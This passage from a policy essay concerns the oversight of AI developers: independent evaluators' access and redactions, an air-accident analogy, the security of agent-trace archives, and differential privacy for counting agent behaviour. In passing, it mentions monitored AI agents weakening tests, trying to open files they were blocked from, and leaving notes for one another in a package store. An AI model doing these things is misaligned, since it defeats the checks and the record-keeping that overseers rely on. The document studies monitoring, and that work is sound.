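In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but the company can still require some redactions.

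According to Anthropic, the evidence redacted from METR's assessment could have sped up other AI developers. This is partly a commercial reason for redacting it, but also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. The reason is hard to dismiss, and an outsider cannot check whether it applies to a particular redaction.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Research on whether humans could lose control of AI has produced few of either, so experts have to argue over the evidence before anyone can write standards. They can't do that if an evaluator publishes only its judgment. This objection applies more strongly to redacting the grounds for a finding than to redacting a detail such as a file path.

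Others doubt that invited reviewers can hold a company to account at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The point about authority seems right, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked. That doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and METR did publish conclusions awkward for Anthropic.

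In November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His argument also supports the two-copy design, in which the public and the overseer can see different versions.

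### The comparison with air accidents

Air-accident investigations show that investigators can publish their findings while keeping recordings secret. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to publish cockpit voice recordings but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it judges relevant. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts to the investigation, but the Board takes charge of the recorders and decides what caused the accident. In the OpenAI and Anthropic reviews, by contrast, the company under review controlled both access and redactions.

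The comparison has limits. Unlike a plane crash, a blocked attempt to open a file may never be noticed. Flight recorders also store a fairly standard set of measurements, while an agent's trace may contain anything from a stranger's medical letter to a working attack, so an AI investigator would need more power to withhold content than the Board has. Letting the investigator, rather than the company, decide which evidence the public needs seems to be the practice most worth copying.

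### Theft, misuse and avoidance

A sealed archive of everything agents have done would be an attractive target for attackers. Encrypting it with separate keys limits what an attacker can read, but the monitor needs the keys to all recent traces, so anyone who took over the monitor could read those traces. The operator should give the monitor only the keys to new runs and withdraw each key after a few days.

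Outside reviewers who hold copies of the raw record give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. Reviewers who work on a company's premises and use its equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, have less need to hold their own copies, but they lose access to the evidence when they leave.

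People with legitimate access can also misuse an archive. A manager might search a coding agent's traces to see which employees ask it the most basic questions, even though the operator kept the traces to detect agent misbehavior. Requiring people to state a reason each time they access the archive makes such misuse harder to hide. This requirement does not help if the company changes the permitted reasons, so the operator should write them into its contracts with customers and employees.

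People may also avoid a tool that keeps everything, or tell it less. Someone with a question about an illness might move to a service that stores nothing, and then no overseer would have a record of what that service's agent did. An operator can make this less likely by keeping tool calls for longer than conversations and explaining the difference clearly. A business customer could hold the raw traces, encrypted with its own key, and agree to release them after a serious incident. The operator would then have to trust the customer not to lose them.

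### Counting without reading

An operator can answer some questions from totals, without anyone reading an individual trace. For example, it needs only two numbers to tell whether agents weaken tests more often than last month. But even totals can expose people. If the count of runs that mention a rare illness rises by one on the day a particular employee starts using the agent, a colleague might guess that the employee mentioned it.

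*Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard that limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to each answer. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of runs that are the same except that one person's runs are missing from $D'$. A method $M$ of answering questions satisfies the standard if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. In words, leaving out any one person can change the probability of any answer only by a limited factor. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

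For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. The distribution's scale is the largest number of runs one person can contribute, divided by $\varepsilon$. If each person contributes at most ten runs and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If 20,000 of the operator's million runs contained a request for credentials, the published count might be 20,011, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But if three runs contained some new and alarming behavior, the published count might be 15 or −8, and nobody could tell from it that the behavior had occurred.

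Aggregates are suited to tracking common behavior and trends, and an operator that cares only about those could delete many of its raw traces after counting. But aggregates cannot show why a particular agent looked for a particular file. They also include only what the operator thought to measure before deleting the traces, and in May 2026 OpenAI would have had little reason to count the notes that agents left for one another in a package store.
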